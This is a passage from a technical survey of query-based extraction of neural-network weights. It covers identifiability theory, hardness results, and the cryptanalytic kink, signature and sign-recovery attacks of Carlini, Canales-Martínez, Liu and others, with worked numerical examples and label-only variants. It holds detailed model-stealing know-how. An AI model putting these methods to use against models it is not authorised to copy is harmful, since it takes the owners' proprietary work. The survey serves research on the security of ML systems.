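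The weights in the clipped network are query-intensive, which means they influence outputs only on rare inputs. The input *s* exposes them, so they are not unreachable. Because of such rare behaviour, guaranteeing that a copy is accurate everywhere takes a very large number of queries. For a class of functions that ReLU networks approximate well, Grohs and Trödler cite a lower bound on the number of queries any algorithm needs to guarantee an error of at most ε on every input. This bound grows as ε^(−*d*), where *d* is the number of input dimensions. With ten input dimensions, cutting the guaranteed error by a factor of ten can require ten billion times as many queries.

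### What unlimited queries reveal about the weights

If a network's outputs on all possible inputs don't determine a weight, no attack that uses queries alone can determine it either. Mathematicians call a network's weights identifiable if its function determines them, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the neurons.

Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, proved that under mild conditions, the function computed by a deep tanh network determines the number of layers, their widths, and the weights and biases, up to changes that leave the function the same. These changes are reordering the neurons in a hidden layer and flipping the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights. The sign flips cancel because tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*).

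Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, sketch the proof. They use tanh(*z*/2) as the activation function and extend it to complex numbers, where it becomes infinite at the odd multiples of π*i*. A first-layer neuron with weight *w* and bias θ on a single input *t* is therefore infinite at the points

$$t = \frac{(2m+1)\pi i - \theta}{w}, \qquad m = 0, \pm 1, \pm 2, \dots$$

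These points are evenly spaced, and their spacing gives the size of *w*. Their position then gives θ, up to a common sign. Near each point, the first-layer neuron sends arbitrarily large values to the second layer, so the second-layer neurons become infinite at points that accumulate around that point. A third layer produces further points that accumulate around those. The number of nested levels gives the depth, and the pattern at each level gives that layer's weights.

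The proof relies on hidden values far outside tanh's normal range. No query can produce these values, but the network's outputs on real inputs still determine them. Someone who knows the function perfectly therefore has enough information to determine the weights, despite tanh's limited range.

Fefferman required all weights to be non-zero and ruled out certain simple ratios between them. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) relaxed these conditions considerably. In Grohs and Trödler's restatement of the relaxed conditions, every hidden neuron needs at least one non-zero incoming and one non-zero outgoing weight, and no two neurons in a layer may have the same incoming weights and bias up to sign. Almost every choice of weights meets these conditions, and the 2*P* + 1 exact outputs then determine the weights as well as the function.

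Grohs and Trödler's result relies on exact outputs. An error in the observed outputs can grow by a factor that they prove is finite but not small. Saturation is an extreme case, since ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds both the tanh of 20 and the tanh of 30 to exactly 1. Grohs and Trödler also summarise their earlier work on tanh networks whose outputs are rounded. Under certain assumptions, the worst-case root-mean-square error of any method falls no faster than one over the square root of the number of queries, so making the copy ten times more accurate takes a hundred times as many queries. This limit holds up to a number of queries that can grow exponentially with depth. Their algorithms also converge only from a starting guess that is already close to the true weights, and they don't say how an attacker would find one.

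### Hidden symmetries in ReLU networks

For ReLU networks, the harmless changes are reordering neurons and rescaling them, as in the two-neuron network. Any other weight change that does not change the function is a hidden symmetry. The weight *w* between A and C above has one, since it can take any positive value without changing the function.

Where two neurons switch on and off determines whether the weight between them shows up in the function. With two input variables, the points where a first-layer neuron switches form a straight line; with more, they form a flat surface. A second-layer neuron's switching line bends where it crosses the line of a first-layer neuron that feeds it, because it receives that neuron's signal on only one side of the crossing. The size of the bend gives the weight connecting them. If the lines never cross, there may be no bend to measure.

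Rolnick and Kording (2020) turned this into a theorem and an algorithm. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) restate the theorem in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*: if the switching surfaces of every pair of neurons in adjacent layers cross, and some technical conditions hold, the network has no hidden symmetries and the crossings reveal its weights. Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved that every architecture whose layers never get wider has some weight settings without hidden symmetries. Grigsby and colleagues proved the same for architectures in which no layer is narrower than the input. In both cases, these settings occupy a positive volume of weight space.

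Grigsby and colleagues also describe four ways in which hidden symmetries arise:

- A neuron never switches on, because no value in the previous layer's reachable set activates it. Small changes to its weights then have no effect.
- Two neurons in adjacent layers are never active together, as with A and C.
- A later ReLU outputs zero wherever some earlier weights would have made a difference.
- The part of the reachable set that matters to a neuron is flat. If three hidden values always satisfy *h*₃ = *h*₁ + *h*₂, for instance, a neuron that adds *h*₁ and *h*₂ behaves exactly like one that reads only *h*₃.

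Each of these is a limit on hidden activations that makes some weights impossible to determine. None of them makes a copy less accurate.

To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues generated 5,000 random networks for each of several architectures. They counted the independent ways in which small changes to the weights could alter each network's function. They took a network that reached the theoretical maximum to be free of hidden symmetries. In the networks below, the input and all hidden layers have the same width:

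| Depth | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Each figure is the share of networks that reached the maximum. Depth makes hidden symmetries much more common. Grigsby and colleagues suggest this is because deeper networks have more neurons that stay inactive and more ReLUs that wipe out earlier differences. Width makes hidden symmetries less common when the number of inputs grows with it, probably because switching surfaces are more likely to cross in higher dimensions. When they fixed the number of inputs at five and widened only the hidden layers, the share fell slightly.

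The method can overstate hidden symmetries. It tests each network on random inputs, so a weight that matters only on very rare inputs may look irrelevant. Grigsby and colleagues found that their conclusions didn't depend on the number of test inputs. They used small, untrained networks and left the effect of training on these shares to future work.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that if the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, some region of weight settings has no hidden symmetries, however deep the network. The maximum number of independent ways to alter the function is therefore the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because each neuron loses one to rescaling. For the two-neuron network, that is 9 − 2 = 7. So no choice of widths above one can guarantee that a ReLU network has unreachable weights.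 The region may be small, though, and Grillo and Montúfar don't claim that trained networks fall inside it.

An owner can't remove all hidden symmetries by pruning useless neurons. Grillo and Montúfar construct networks in which removing any neuron changes the function, but the weights can still vary continuously without affecting any output.

### How many queries a copy takes

Identifiability concerns what an attacker could learn from a complete record of the function, but a real attacker has limited queries and computing time. For networks with one hidden ReLU layer, these limits don't protect the function. Chen, Klivans and Meka give an algorithm that copies any such network to within a chosen average squared error on normally distributed inputs. Its query count and running time grow only polynomially with the number of input variables and neurons, the size of the weights and biases, and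 the required accuracy.

Chen, Klivans and Meka's algorithm queries the network along a random line and compares the network's slope across many short intervals. A change in slope means a neuron has switched on or off, and the size of the change in each input direction gives that neuron's weights. Two nearly identical neurons may switch so close together that no reasonable number of queries can separate them. The algorithm then keeps one representative of the group and uses linear regression to find how much each representative contributes. They note that recovering all the weights in a bounded number of queries is impossible in general. In such cases the attacker gets the function but not all of the weights.

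Extraction doesn't always require exact answers. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for learning a single ReLU neuron from queries, even when the answers contain arbitrary errors. Its error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest error any ReLU neuron could achieve, plus a small amount the attacker chooses.

Daniely and Granot go further and recover networks exactly, but they need assumptions about the weights. With one hidden layer, they assume only that no critical points coincide or lie too close together. A tiny random change to the weights ensures this with very high probability. The number of queries is then roughly proportional to the number of first-layer weights. With two hidden layers, they also require that the first has no more neurons than the network has inputs, and that changing any of that layer's outputs always changes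 the final output. The second condition holds for most networks whose second hidden layer has at least 3.5 times as many neurons as the first.

These conditions rule out most of the obstacles that could arise from limits on hidden activations. The first layer is contractive, so its width normally makes no values unreachable, and no later ReLU can completely block a change in its outputs. The clipped secret-string network fails both conditions because its first layer has twice as many neurons as inputs and its output is flat almost everywhere.

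### Networks whose behaviour is hard to copy

*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves that some ReLU networks hide their function as well as their weights. The proof builds on pseudorandom functions, a standard cryptographic tool that uses a secret key to turn bit strings into bits. Without the key, no efficient attacker can tell the outputs from coin flips, even after choosing many inputs and seeing the results.

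A ReLU network of fixed depth can compute such a function, but it also accepts real numbers, and the secret-string example shows how quickly these can give a secret away. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues therefore put a conversion step in front, which they adapt from Daniely and Vardi. In its simplest form, it gives the network

$$\tilde f(z) = \max\big(0,\; f(\widetilde{\mathrm{sign}}(z)) - \mathrm{bad}(z)\big).$$

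The function $\widetilde{\mathrm{sign}}$ turns each real input into a bit, 1 if it is positive and 0 if not. No continuous function can do this exactly near zero, so the term "bad" becomes large there and forces the output to zero. An attacker therefore learns no more from a real-valued query than from a query with the corresponding bit string.

The conversion does the same job as the clipping, but the resulting network is harder to copy. A copy of the clipped network can always output zero and almost always be right, whereas a copy of a pseudorandom function that always gives the same answer is often wrong, because the function's output is unpredictable on a large share of ordinary inputs. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues conclude that no efficient algorithm can copy all ReLU networks above a certain fixed depth to within a small constant average error, even if it receives the raw output for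 any real input it chooses. The theorem depends on either decisional Diffie–Hellman or Learning with Errors, two widely used cryptographic assumptions. In this construction, the unpredictability comes from the cryptography, and the limit on hidden values only stops real-valued queries from bypassing the secret.

One hidden layer is thus too few to hide the function, and some larger fixed number is enough, but nobody knows the smallest number that works. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues link this question to an open problem in computer science, namely how shallow a circuit can be and still compute a pseudorandom function.

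Random weights can also make a function hard to learn without any cryptographic design. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (Das, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2019) studies networks in which every hidden activation is +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the pre-activation. It tracks the cosine of the angle between the activation vectors for two similar inputs, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the cosine is *c* at one layer, it averages (2/π) arcsin(*c*) at the next. Starting from 0.9, repeating this formula gives 0.71, 0.51, 0.34, 0.22 and 0.14, so after a few layers the activations show little sign that the inputs were similar.

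Das and colleagues use this to show that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn such networks once their depth grows faster than the logarithm of the number of inputs. These algorithms use only approximate averages over random inputs, and they include gradient descent, the usual training method. The result doesn't cover an attacker who chooses individual queries, for example by changing one input bit at a time to find where the output flips.

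Hardness results like these rule out an efficient method that works for every network in a class, but a particular trained network may still be easy to copy. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* describes the attack by Carlini and colleagues as achieving functionally equivalent extraction on ReLU networks with any number of hidden layers. That doesn't contradict the lower bound, because they tested the attack on ordinary networks and never proved that it works on every network. To get the theorem's protection, an owner would have to build a cipher into the network.

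Training is unlikely to produce a pseudorandom function by accident. If a developer trained a network efficiently from examples and it performs its task well, the task can be learned from examples, which the cryptographic assumptions rule out for pseudorandom functions. An attacker with similar data and computing power could repeat the training. The same reasoning doesn't extend to the network's mistakes. In the experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, retraining on the original data didn't fully reproduce them. No known theorem establishes how many queries it takes to copy those mistakes from a deep trained network.

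## Attacks on ReLU networks that return numerical outputs

No theoretical result establishes how hard it is to copy an ordinary trained network with many layers, so the evidence comes from experiments. The best-documented experiments attack ReLU networks that return their raw outputs. The attacker knows the network's depth and layer widths, can send any real numbers as input, and receives answers in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. Even with these advantages, attacks stalled at about the third hidden layer until 2025, in large part because of limits on hidden activations.

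### Kinks in the output

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so along any line through the input space, its output changes at a constant rate until some neuron switches on or off. The change in rate there appears as a kink in the output's graph. Each kink marks a critical point, an input at which some neuron's pre-activation is zero.

The two-neuron network from the beginning shows how an attacker uses this:

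$$z_A = 2x_1 + x_2 - 1, \qquad z_B = x_1 - x_2 + 2, \qquad y = 3\max(0, z_A) - 2\max(0, z_B) + 1 .$$

The attacker knows none of these numbers. They hold *x*₂ at 0 and vary *x*₁. At *x*₁ = 0 the output is −3, and a second query nearby gives a slope of −2. At *x*₁ = 1 the output is −2, and another nearby query gives a slope of 4. The lines through these two points with these slopes meet at *x*₁ = 0.5, where both equal −4. The attacker queries (0.5, 0) and gets −4, so the interval almost certainly contains a single kink, which the attacker has located with five queries.

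If the attacker had started at *x*₁ = −3, where the output is constant at 1, the lines would have met at 1.75, outside the interval. The interval must then contain more than one kink, so the attacker would halve it and try again. Carlini and colleagues find kinks by intersecting lines because an ordinary binary search needs another query for each additional bit of precision.

### From a kink to a signature

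At the critical point (0.5, 0), the attacker takes a small step forwards and an equally small step backwards, adds the two outputs, and subtracts twice the output at the critical point itself. Everything that varies in a straight line cancels, including neuron B's contribution. What remains comes from neuron A alone. With steps of 0.1, the results are:

| Direction of the step | Output forwards | Output backwards | Sum minus 2 · (−4) |
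|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −3.6 | −3.8 | 0.6 |
| (0, 1) | −3.5 | −4.2 | 0.3 |
| (1, 1) | −3.1 | −4.0 | 0.9 |

The first two rows show that A's weight on *x*₁ is twice the size of its weight on *x*₂. In the third row the two effects add up, so the weights have the same sign; opposite signs would have given 0.3. A's incoming weights are therefore proportional to (2, 1). Since the pre-activation is zero at (0.5, 0), the bias on the same scale is −1.

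In general, a step of size ε in the direction Δ from a critical point *x*\* gives

$$f(x^* + \varepsilon\Delta) + f(x^* - \varepsilon\Delta) - 2f(x^*) = \varepsilon\, c\, |w \cdot \Delta| ,$$

where *w* stands for the neuron's incoming weights and *c* for the effect of its activation on the output, which is 3 for neuron A. Comparing directions removes the unknown *c* and leaves the neuron's signature, its incoming weights up to a common scale and sign. The same procedure at (−2, 0), where neuron B switches, gives the signature (1, −1).

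### Which side of the kink is active

A signature doesn't show on which side of the kink the neuron is active. The functions max(0, *z*) and max(0, −*z*) have the same kink and differ only by the linear function *z*, which could also come from other neurons. The attacker must determine the sign, because a ReLU with the wrong sign passes on the wrong values, but can leave the scale undecided, because the next layer's weights absorb any positive factor.

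To determine A's sign, the attacker needs a step that changes A's pre-activation but not B's. B's signature is (1, −1), so raising both inputs by the same amount leaves its pre-activation unchanged. The last row of the table already contains this step. The output rises from −4 to −3.1 in the forward direction but stays at −4 in the backward direction, because A is inactive there and B's pre-activation hasn't changed. A is therefore active on the forward side, where 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 is positive, so its sign is plus. With both signs known, the attacker can use the outputs at (−2, 0), (0.5, 0) and (1, 0) to solve for the output neuron's weights and bias.

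The 100,000-parameter network that Carlini and colleagues extracted had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output. Their attack used three million queries and produced a copy whose output differed from the original's by at most about 3 · 10⁻⁸. The earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues used 1.2 million queries on the same network, and its copy had a worst-case error of about 34.

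Their deeper targets were far smaller. The largest had two hidden layers and 4,020 weights. The deepest had three hidden layers, of 20, 10 and 10 neurons, and 1,110 weights. They extracted it with about 230,000 queries.

### Gaps left by inactive neurons

The attacker solves for the weights in a deeper layer by making small random changes to the input. At a typical critical point, about half the neurons in the preceding layer are inactive, so the measurements contain no information about the weights attached to those neurons.

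Suppose a neuron takes input from five neurons in the preceding layer, with weights (2, −1, 4, 3, 5). At one of its critical points, only neurons 1, 2 and 4 of that layer are active, and the attacker finds (1, −0.5, ?, 1.5, ?). At another, only neurons 1, 2 and 5 are active, and the attacker finds (4, −2, ?, ?, 10). The entries for neurons 1 and 2 have the same ratio in both results, which suggests that both critical points belong to the same neuron. Multiplying the first result by 4 and merging the two gives (4, −2, ?, 6, 10), which is twice the true weights, with the third still unknown.

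The attacker looks for the missing weights by following the surface formed by the neuron's critical points. This surface bends wherever a neuron in an earlier layer switches between active and inactive, so crossing a bend can lead to critical points where a previously inactive neuron is active. A weight stays missing only if the attacker never finds a critical point where the neuron feeding it is active. No single input has to activate all five neurons, so the weights aren't protected just because some combination of hidden values never occurs.

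### Layers too wide to invert

The attacker found A's sign by changing A's pre-activation while holding B's constant. If the first layer had a third neuron with pre-activation *x*₁, the attacker would have to keep both *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₁ constant to isolate A. That would fix both inputs, so A's pre-activation could not change either. Sign recovery by inversion therefore fails in an expansive layer, which has more neurons than inputs.

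Inactive neurons cause the same failure in deep layers of constant width, because they leave the attacker too few independent directions. Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimate that inversion works throughout a network only if each layer is about half as wide as the one before it.

Where inversion fails, Carlini and colleagues try every combination of signs. They test each combination using critical points of a neuron in the next layer. At all of these points, the same weighted sum of the current layer's activations, plus a bias, must equal zero. If the attacker computes the activations with wrong signs, almost certainly no such sum exists. This takes few queries, but a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations. The limit on hidden values therefore makes finding the signs, which is easy when inversion works, impossible with this method.

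Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed the exponential search. They solve for all the signs in a layer at once if the attacker can still move its pre-activations in enough directions. In the two-neuron network, the attacker starts at (0, 0) and raises each input separately by 0.1, which changes the output by −0.2 and +0.2. The attacker knows from the signatures how much each pre-activation changed, and solving two equations gives an effect of 0 for A and −2 for B. Neuron A is therefore inactive at (0, 0) and B is active, which determines both signs.

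For most other layers, the attacker uses a statistical method called the neuron wiggle. The attacker chooses the small step that most changes the target neuron's pre-activation, although other neurons will also react. On the active side of the kink, both the target and the other neurons contribute to the change in output, while on the inactive side only the other neurons do. The attacker therefore guesses that the side with the larger change is the active one.

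If the target contributes 5 and the others −2, the two changes have sizes 3 and 2, and the guess is right. If the target contributes only 3, the sizes are 1 and 2, and the guess is wrong. The attacker therefore repeats the test at 200 critical points and takes the majority result. Repeating the test doesn't help in the last hidden layer, where each neuron's effect on the output is the same at every input, so the attack uses a separate set of linear equations there.

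They tested these methods on their image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, which has about 1.2 million parameters. Finding the signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. But they assumed the attacker already had every neuron's signature, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could extract the network from scratch.

### Signatures become the bottleneck

In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) combined the two halves of the attack, signature recovery and sign recovery, and timed them. They sped up sign recovery by a factor of up to 14.8. For larger networks, it then took as little as 0.002% of the total time, and signature recovery took nearly all the rest. The combined attack took 98 minutes to extract a network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters, trained on MNIST handwritten digits.

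They also found that collecting more critical points doesn't recover every sign. For many networks, the number of correct signs stopped growing after about 25 points per neuron. The difficult neurons have weights close to those of other neurons in the same layer, so any step that moves one of them also moves its neighbours.Shifting such a neuron closer to its neighbours led the majority vote to give the wrong sign with high confidence, while shifting it away led to the right sign, also with high confidence.

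A wrong sign affects the copy's behaviour as well as its weights. In an image classifier with eight layers of 128 neurons, one wrong sign in the second layer reduced the copy's accuracy to about 94.5% of the original's. Such an error can also ruin the recovery of the next layer, because the attacker computes that layer's inputs incorrectly.

The attack failed on a deeper digit network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons. After 36 hours it had recovered only six of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer, even though it started with perfect copies of the first three layers. More computing time seemed unlikely to help, and depth looked like a real defence.

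### Too few independent directions

*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) traced much of this failure to a shortage of equations. The older attack assumed that the measurements at one critical point determine the weights attached to all the active neurons in the preceding layer, but in a deep network they often leave some of those weights undetermined.

Suppose three neurons are active in the second layer but only two in the first. Small steps at the input can then move the second layer's three activations in only two independent directions. If the change in *h*₃ always equals the sum of the changes in *h*₁ and *h*₂, a third-layer neuron with the weights (1, 2, 3) responds to every small step from this critical point exactly as one with the weights (4, 5, 0) does. The linear system is rank-deficient, meaning it has fewer independent equations than unknowns, and an attacker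 who accepts whichever solution the computer returns will usually have the wrong signature.

At another critical point, other first-layer neurons are active. There, the change in *h*₃ might equal the change in *h*₁ minus the change in *h*₂, so that the weights (1, 2, 3) act like (4, −1, 0). Only multiples of (1, 2, 3) fit both sets of measurements. Liu and colleagues therefore keep the whole set of possible solutions at each critical point and look for the overlap between sets. They combine two points only if there is at least one equation to spare, which serves as a check that both kinks come from the same neuron. (The example above has none to spare, so it would need more neurons that are active at both points.)

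The shortage gets worse with depth, because the earlier layer with the fewest active neurons limits the number of independent directions for every later layer. As a rough illustration, suppose each earlier layer independently has a 60% chance of having enough active neurons. A single critical point would then determine the fourth layer's weights at most 36% of the time, and the eighth layer's less than 5% of the time.

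In a digit network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, Liu and colleagues found that only about 6% of the fourth layer's critical points gave a system with a unique solution. By finding where solution sets overlapped, they could use at least 90% of the critical points. Different inputs are restricted in different ways, so combining them revealed most of the weights.

The same pooling helps recover signs. At a single input, the attacker may not be able to move a layer in enough directions to solve for all its signs. Liu and colleagues add steps from neighbouring regions where the earlier layers have different activation patterns but the later layers have the same one. If equations are still missing, they fill in the neuron wiggle's highest-confidence signs. On the digit network with eight neurons per layer, the wiggle alone got five of eight signs right in three layers, while the combined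 method got all of them right. On the classifier with 256 neurons per layer, the wiggle made 15 mistakes and the combined method made none. As before, the sign tests assumed that the attacker knew the preceding layers.

### Kinks from deeper layers

Searching for critical points turns up neurons from every layer, and the attacker can't directly see which layer a critical point belongs to. Carlini and colleagues expected that treating a deeper neuron as if it belonged to the target layer would give a different, meaningless signature at each critical point, so any signature that came up repeatedly would have to be genuine.

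Liu and colleagues show that a deep neuron can produce the same false signature more than once, which makes it look like a neuron in the target layer. This happens when two of its kinks occur at inputs with the same activation pattern in the layers between it and the target layer, because those layers then act as the same fixed matrix both times. It happens often in narrow networks because they have few activation patterns.

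Their main filter checks how the surface of critical points bends. Assuming the neuron belongs to the target layer, they predict where the surface should continue and query up to 100 places where it meets neurons they have already recovered. If the kink is missing at one of these places, the surface has bent at a neuron they don't yet know, so the kink must come from a deeper layer. They then discard signatures that have few supporting kinks or match many kinks already identified as deep.

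This problem is much smaller in wider networks. In an attack on the fourth layer of a network with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons, 100,000 critical points produced 189 repeated signatures, of which only three were false. But comparing so many critical points with one another takes a great deal of computing, which is reportedly the main obstacle to going much deeper in wide networks.

### Eight hidden layers from start to finish

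Liu and colleagues then ran the whole attack without giving it any correct layers along the way. Two of their networks had eight hidden layers of eight neurons, one trained on small photographs from CIFAR-10 and the other on MNIST digits. A third, also for digits, had eight layers of 16 neurons.

The evaluation is based on effective weights. A weight is effective if some permitted input activates both of the neurons it connects. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the original network uses no effective weight that the copy lacks. On those inputs, any error in the copy comes from imprecise weights.

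| | Photographs, width 8 | Digits, width 8 | Digits, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | 3,072 and 10 | 784 and 1 | 784 and 1 |
| Outcome | all layers | all layers | stopped at layer 7 |
| Effective weights recovered | 99.90% | 99.68% | – |
| Lowest share in any layer reached | 90.32% | 85.37% | 76.39% |
| Coverage of the whole network | 73.47% | 74.82% | – |
| Queries | about 930 million | about 300 million | – |
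| Running time | 19.5 hours | 1.8 hours | – |

The copy of the photograph network had a relative error of at most 3.6 · 10⁻⁴ on 73% of the input space, and the copy of the narrow digit network had a relative error of at most 3 · 10⁻⁵ on 75%. These were the first complete extractions of networks this deep.

The high shares of recovered weights overstate the attack's success, because most of the weights are in the first layer, where the attacker controls the input directly. In the narrow digit network, the first layer holds 6,272 of about 6,700 weights. In that network's fifth to eighth layers, the attack missed 7% to 15% of the effective weights. A few missing weights were enough to leave a quarter of the input space uncovered.

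The full attack failed on the wider digit network. In the seventh layer, it recovered only 12 of 16 signatures, and too imprecisely to find the signs and continue. When Liu and colleagues supplied the correct earlier layers, the attack recovered at least 93% of the effective weights in each deeper layer of the same network, including the fourth, which the older attack had failed to get past. They identify rounding errors, which build up from layer to layer, as the main limit on the end-to-end attack.

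These errors come partly from the arbitrary scale of each signature. In one layer, the largest scale factor was 289 times the smallest, which made the equations for the next layer very sensitive to small mistakes. Rescaling the equations before solving them made the recovered weights about ten times more precise in the third layer of the narrow digit network.

### Which weights stay hidden

Liu and colleagues sort the weights that they failed to recover into three groups, according to when the sending and receiving neurons are active:

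| Group | Both neurons active | Sender active, receiver inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Non-effective | never | sometimes or never |
| Effective but "unreachable" | on some inputs | never |
| Effective but query-intensive | on some inputs | on some inputs |

Non-effective weights are strictly unreachable, like the weight *w* between neurons A and C in the earlier one-input network, so a copy doesn't need them. Suitable kinks exist for query-intensive weights, but the search hasn't found them yet.

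Liu and colleagues use the word "unreachable" for weights that do influence the output but that their kind of attack can't see. "Kink-hidden" describes them better. The attack learns a neuron's weights from its own kinks, and at every kink of the receiving neuron, the sending neuron happens to be inactive. A network with one input *x* shows how this can happen:

$$D = \max(0, x), \qquad A = \max(0, x-1), \qquad y = C = \max\big(0,\; D + wA - \tfrac12\big).$$

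Let *w* be 2. Neuron C switches on at *x* = ½, where A is still inactive, and never switches off, so C's only kink gives no information about *w*. But *w* does affect the output, which rises by 1 per unit just below *x* = 1 and by 3 per unit above it. In this tiny network, the attacker could work out *w* from A's kink at *x* = 1, where the slope changes by exactly *w*. In a larger network, A's kink combines its effects through many later neurons, some still unknown, so isolating one weight would be much harder. Liu and colleagues describe these weights as beyond current extraction strategies, which is a weaker claim than that no attack can recover them.

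To count the three groups, they attacked each layer separately and assumed perfect knowledge of all earlier ones:

| Network | Critical points | Non-effective | Kink-hidden | Query-intensive | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, width 8 | 3,000 | 98 | 5 | 18 | 91.75% |
| Digits, width 8 | 3,000 | 104 | 8 | 11 | 74.12% |
| Digits, width 8 | 6,000 | 102 | 8 | 5 | 74.78% |
| Digits, width 16 | 3,000 | 130 | 0 | 25 | 71.35% |
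| Digits, width 16 | 6,000 | 96 | 0 | 7 | 79.53% |

By far the largest group consists of weights that the attacker doesn't need. The figures for this group may be too high. A weight that never affects the output can't be recovered from any kink, so the fall from 130 to 96 suggests that some of these weights affect it on inputs too rare for random testing to find.

### What width changes

Doubling the number of critical points recovered only 0.9% more weights in each digit network, but it raised coverage much more in the wider one. In the network of width 16, which had no kink-hidden weights, coverage rose from 71.35% to 79.53%. In the network of width 8, it rose only from 74.12% to 74.78% because all eight kink-hidden weights stayed hidden.

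The wider network also had a smaller share of non-effective weights. With 3,000 critical points, they made up about 23% of the weights after the first layer at width 8 and about 7% at width 16. This fits the geometry of the reachable set, because a wider layer usually leaves more independent directions in which its activations can vary. That makes it more likely that some input activates both neurons in a given pair, or activates the sender while the receiver is about to switch.

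One digit network of each width is weak evidence, though. The photograph network is just as narrow as the first digit network and has five kink-hidden weights, yet its coverage was almost 18 percentage points higher. How often a missing weight is active matters more than how many are missing. Liu and colleagues attribute the low coverage of one layer in their end-to-end attack on the narrow digit network to a single kink-hidden weight that is active on 11% of inputs.

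If the pattern holds, structural limits offer the least protection in wide networks, which are the kind companies use. Width still makes extraction harder because it multiplies the computation needed and leaves more room for rounding errors. Faster computers and more careful numerical methods can reduce both obstacles, but more queries of the same kind don't expose a weight hidden at the kinks, where ReLUs switch on or off.

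### How far the results carry over

Researchers have extracted only tiny networks from start to finish. The largest of these with eight hidden layers has about 25,000 weights, 98% of them in the first layer. For networks with 256 neurons per layer, researchers have tested only parts of the attack, such as recovering the signs when the signatures are already known.

The attacks also need very precise outputs because they compare outputs at almost identical inputs, where most of the leading digits cancel and the useful information is in the last digits. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that adding noise to the computation, or returning only a label, would easily break their attack. Label-only attacks have to find critical points another way. Returning scores instead of logits offers less protection because the kinks remain visible after the conversion, as Canales-Martínez and colleagues point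 out.

Most public services would also reject the queries. Liu and colleagues let every input range from −1,000 to 1,000, because almost all the neurons switch somewhere in a region that large. If a service accepts only valid pixel values, more neurons will stay permanently on or off. The attacker will then recover fewer weights but also need fewer to reproduce what the service does. Coverage is measured over random points in the large region, almost none of which look like a handwritten digit. A copy with 75% coverage could therefore be right on a higher or lower share of real digits.

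Researchers have begun to relax other assumptions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* does not require the attacker to know the layer widths in advance. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* attacks convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across an image. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had already argued that their methods carry over to these networks, since a convolution is a fully connected layer in which many weights are zero or equal. They also found that having several outputs helps the attacker, because a neuron whose effect is too faint to detect in one output may be detectable in another.

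The number of queries remains a serious obstacle. Extracting the narrow digit network took about 300 million queries, or roughly 45,000 per weight, and Carlini and colleagues list detecting attacks in progress as one promising defence. An attacker who only wants a working classifier can use far fewer queries by training a copy, which Jagielski and colleagues did with 4,000.

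## Attacks that see only the label, and neurons that almost never switch

A service that returns only a label hides the kinks that the raw-output attacks rely on, because a neuron can switch on or off and change the slope of every logit while the label stays "cat". Several of the raw-output papers therefore called label-only answers a defence, as *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* points out. But labels still reveal the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes, and a switching neuron can bend that boundary.

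### Following the decision boundary

Suppose the service for the earlier two-neuron network answers "cat" if *y* is positive and "dog" otherwise. The attacker learns that (0, 0) is a dog and (0, 2) is a cat, then repeatedly halves the gap between the two points until the search reaches the boundary at (0, 1.2). A second search finds another boundary point at (0.1, 1.12). To the right, the boundary continues along the line through these two boundary points, 4*x*₁ + 5*x*₂ = 6. To the left, it follows that line only as far as (−1/6, 4/3), where neuron A switches and the boundary turns to follow *x*₂ = *x*₁ + 1.5.

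*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) calls such a corner a dual point, because it is both on the decision boundary and a critical point of some neuron. A single dual point doesn't determine A's weights here, since many lines pass through it. Suppose the service also has a class "horse", and the boundary between dog and horse bends at (1, −1) because A switches there too. The line through both corners is 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1, which gives A's signature, (2, 1).

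With more inputs, each dual point gives more information. The attacker measures the direction of the flat piece of boundary on each side of the bend. To do this, they step slightly off the boundary and find how far they must move along each input to return. From (0, 1.16), the distances are 0.05 along *x*₁ and 0.04 along *x*₂. Their reciprocals, 20 and 25, have the same ratio as the coefficients 4 and 5. Each distance needs its own binary search, so a single dual point takes many queries in a network with 784 inputs. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute its outputs at the dual points and repeat the procedure for the second layer.

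Neuron B never bends the boundary between cat and dog. Where it switches, *y* is at least 1, so the label is "cat" on both sides. An attacker who sees only these two labels can't find where B switches, but a copy without B's ReLU would still give the same label as the original network on every input.

In general, the attacker can locate a neuron's switching surface only where it meets the decision boundary. The search starts from random inputs, so in practice the attacker can find the surface only if the neuron is active on some of those inputs and inactive on others.

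### From four neurons to a million parameters

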